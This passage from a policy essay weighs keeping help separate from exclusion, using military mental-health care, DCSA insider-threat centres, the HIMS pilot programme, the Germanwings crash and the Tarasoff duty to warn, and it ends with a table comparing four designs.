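Some evidence suggests that seeking care early is safer for a career than waiting. Rowan and Campise (2006), in *A Multisite Study of Air Force Outpatient Behavioral Health Treatment-Seeking Patterns and Career Impact*, found that clinicians were far less likely to make recommendations that could affect a career when people came on their own than when commanders sent them. The two groups differed in more than timing, because commanders probably sent people whose problems were already affecting their work. The study also predates the 2011 instruction, so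 it cannot show whether clinicians now follow the presumption.

### Insider-threat centres

An insider-threat centre looks for employees who might leak secrets, sabotage systems or attack colleagues. It works by combining information that other offices hold separately, so a strict separation rule would defeat its purpose.

The case of Aaron Alexis shows why governments want such centres. Alexis, a contractor's employee with a Secret clearance, killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in September 2013. Weeks earlier he had told police in Rhode Island that he was hearing voices, and the police had informed security staff at the local naval base. His employer had briefly withdrawn his access and then restored it without telling the Navy about its concerns. Nobody put these warnings together. The Defense Department's central office for this work, now part of DCSA, grew out of the reviews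 that followed.

The official aim is to help people before they do harm and to remove them only if help fails or the danger is immediate. Like the department's Prevention, Assistance and Response programme, this approach depends on an office to consider both whether Pruitt needs a debt adviser and whether she is a threat, often from the same file.

DCSA plans to make this assessment more systematic. According to MeriTalk, James Shappell, who directs the centre, told an industry webinar that the agency was matching its data to two existing instruments. The WAVR-21 assesses the risk of workplace violence, and the TRAP-18 assesses the risk of terrorism by individuals. Shappell said the matching would reveal gaps in the data and bring a human analyst into a case sooner. He also hoped that combining AI with expert judgement would reduce bias.

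Both instruments rely on *structured professional judgement*. A trained assessor works through a fixed list of factors, 21 in one case and 18 in the other, and then forms an overall view. The assessor does not add up points, because one specific threat may matter more than ten minor worries. Working through the full list stops the assessor from concentrating on whichever fact is most vivid.

Matching the lists to databases changes how they work. Assessors normally use them after somebody has raised a concern, and they can interview people who know the employee. Software can find an arrest or a debt in records. The WAVR-21 also covers stabilising influences that make violence less likely, such as a supportive husband or a trusted supervisor, but software will rarely find these. An automated version may therefore make Pruitt look riskier than a proper assessment would.

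Searching the whole workforce also lowers the base rate, so most people flagged could be false positives, as in the polygraph example. Neither instrument tests for selling secrets, so an adjudicator could not tell from a high rating whether Pruitt's debt makes her a security risk.

Research gives some support to helping employees first. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) describes how personal vulnerabilities, stress and troubling behaviour can build up to an attack or a leak, and how a clumsy response by the employer can make matters worse. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore and colleagues, 2016) found fewer insider incidents at organisations whose staff felt better supported. The survey was small, and the causation could run the other way, because an employer may start to treat everyone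 with suspicion after an incident. Following employees after an alert would provide better evidence, but the Defense Department does not appear to publish how many its centres help, suspend or remove, or what happens to them afterwards.

### Steps with a way back

A centre that cannot keep data for help and data for exclusion apart can still give the power to help and the power to restrict to different people. The analyst who finds Pruitt's debt could arrange a counsellor's call but have no authority to suspend her. An official who had not offered the help would have to approve each restriction and record why a lighter one would not be enough.

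The steps might run like this:

1. A voluntary call, which Pruitt can decline without penalty.
2. An agreed plan, such as regular repayments, with a date on which it ends.
3. Removal of her access to the one system where her debt creates a risk.
4. A suspension that lapses after thirty days unless an official gives new reasons.
5. Revocation, with an explanation of what she would need to show to return.

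Someone who has threatened colleagues may have to start at the fourth or fifth step. For everyone else, the expiry dates would provide much of the protection against prolonged exclusion, because access would return even if a busy office did nothing.

American airlines have used a similar approach to alcohol dependence since the 1970s. Under a programme called HIMS, the airline removes the pilot from flying and helps arrange treatment. Doctors, managers and fellow pilots then monitor the pilot's recovery, and the FAA decides when the pilot can return. Thousands of pilots have gone back to work this way. The programme shows that help and exclusion can work together when there is a clear process for returning. However, pilots whose careers are at stake have an unusually strong reason to complete treatment, and the monitoring can last for years.

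### Germanwings and the case against separation

On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The BEA, the French accident investigation agency, reported that a doctor had diagnosed a possible psychosis two weeks before the crash and recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. Another doctor had prescribed antidepressants. The co-pilot also had certificates stating that he was unfit for work, but he kept them from the airline. None of the doctors told the airline or the aviation authority.

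This is the strongest evidence against keeping help and exclusion apart. The doctors who were there to help him had the information, but confidentiality kept it from the people who could have grounded him. A phone call from one of the doctors would have made better screening unnecessary.

German law allowed doctors to break confidentiality to prevent an imminent danger, but they risked prison if they did so without justification, and the BEA found no clear guidance on when it was justified. It recommended clearer rules that would require doctors to tell the authorities when a patient's health is very likely to threaten public safety, and protect doctors who do so in good faith.

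The investigators recommended peer support for pilots and ways to reduce the financial harm of losing a licence, as well as less privacy. They thought that the co-pilot had probably feared losing his career, and that he lacked insurance against the loss of income. A rule that increased pilots' fear of exclusion could have kept him away from doctors entirely. Since 2021, European airlines have had to assess pilots' mental health before they start work and offer them a support programme.

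### What a duty to warn costs

The best-known exception to medical confidentiality comes from a California case. In 1969 a student told a therapist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman. Campus police questioned him and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to another person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Many American states now impose such a duty, while others only permit therapists to give a warning.

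This exception is narrow when it requires a serious threat against someone identifiable, so most patients can be confident that it does not apply to them. But it might well not have covered the Germanwings co-pilot, because his doctors did not report hearing a threat against anyone. To cover his case, a rule would have to apply to a diagnosis combined with a dangerous job, as the BEA's proposal does, and it would then also cover many pilots who would never hurt anybody.

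The cost to trust can be put into a simple rule. Suppose that treatment alone would prevent a share *t* of the disasters that dangerous patients would otherwise cause, and that treatment plus a report to the authorities would prevent a larger share, *r*. Let *s* be the share of these patients who would still confide in a doctor if they knew about the reporting rule. The rule then prevents more disasters only if

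**s > t / r**

If treatment alone prevents 60 per cent of disasters among patients who confide in their doctors, and adding a report raises this to 90 per cent, at least two-thirds of the dangerous patients must keep talking for a reporting rule to do as well as treatment alone. Out of 100 potential disasters, doctors would prevent 60 without the rule. With it, they would prevent 72 if 80 per cent of the patients still confided, but only 54 if 60 per cent did. These figures are invented, and they don't account for harmless patients who may also stop talking.

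There is some evidence of this harm. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared American states before and after they introduced a mandatory duty to warn, and estimated that the duty raised homicides by about 5 per cent. Patients may have become less open, or therapists more reluctant to treat violent people. The estimate is uncertain because state homicide rates change for many reasons and the study had no data on what patients told their therapists. It is still a good reason not to assume that a broader duty saves more lives.

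A workable exception for Pruitt's counsellor would therefore specify in advance which dangers justify disclosure, what evidence is required and who receives the information. For example, the counsellor might have to tell a designated doctor if Pruitt described a plan to hurt someone or hand over secrets, but could otherwise share nothing about her debt or mood. The doctor could remove her from the relevant duties for a few days while someone assessed the risk. Pruitt should hear all this before her first session, because discovering the exception afterwards would damage her trust, and that of every colleague she tells, more than knowing about it when she decided to speak.

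### The four designs compared

| | Hello Baby | Aviation safety reports | Military mental health care | Insider-threat centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What is separated** | Scores from investigators. The same department runs both services. | Reporters' names from the regulator, through a separate agency with no power to punish. | Most treatment information from commanders. The same clinician may still treat and certify. | Very little data. A centre can separate the power to help from the power to exclude. |
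| **Main exceptions** | Staff must report suspected abuse. Caseworkers can see that a family takes part and ask about it. | Crimes and accidents. Deliberate acts and lack of competence also lose the waiver of penalties. | Serious risk to self, others or mission; hospital care; sensitive jobs. | Sharing is normal, so the limits matter more than the exceptions. |
| **Who can change the rule** | The county department. | The FAA, through public rulemaking for the regulations and more easily for the waiver. | The Defense Department. | The executive branch and each agency, within the law. |
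| **Evidence that it holds** | Fewer investigations, but no published check on who sees the scores. | Fifty years of reports and, according to NASA, no breach of confidentiality. | Little direct evidence on whether clinicians follow the presumption. | No published outcomes for people helped, suspended or removed. |
| **Where it works best** | Offers of help that do little harm if the score is wrong. | Mistakes that are over and that others can learn from. | Conditions that need treatment but seldom endanger anyone. | Dangers that become visible only when several offices share what they know. |
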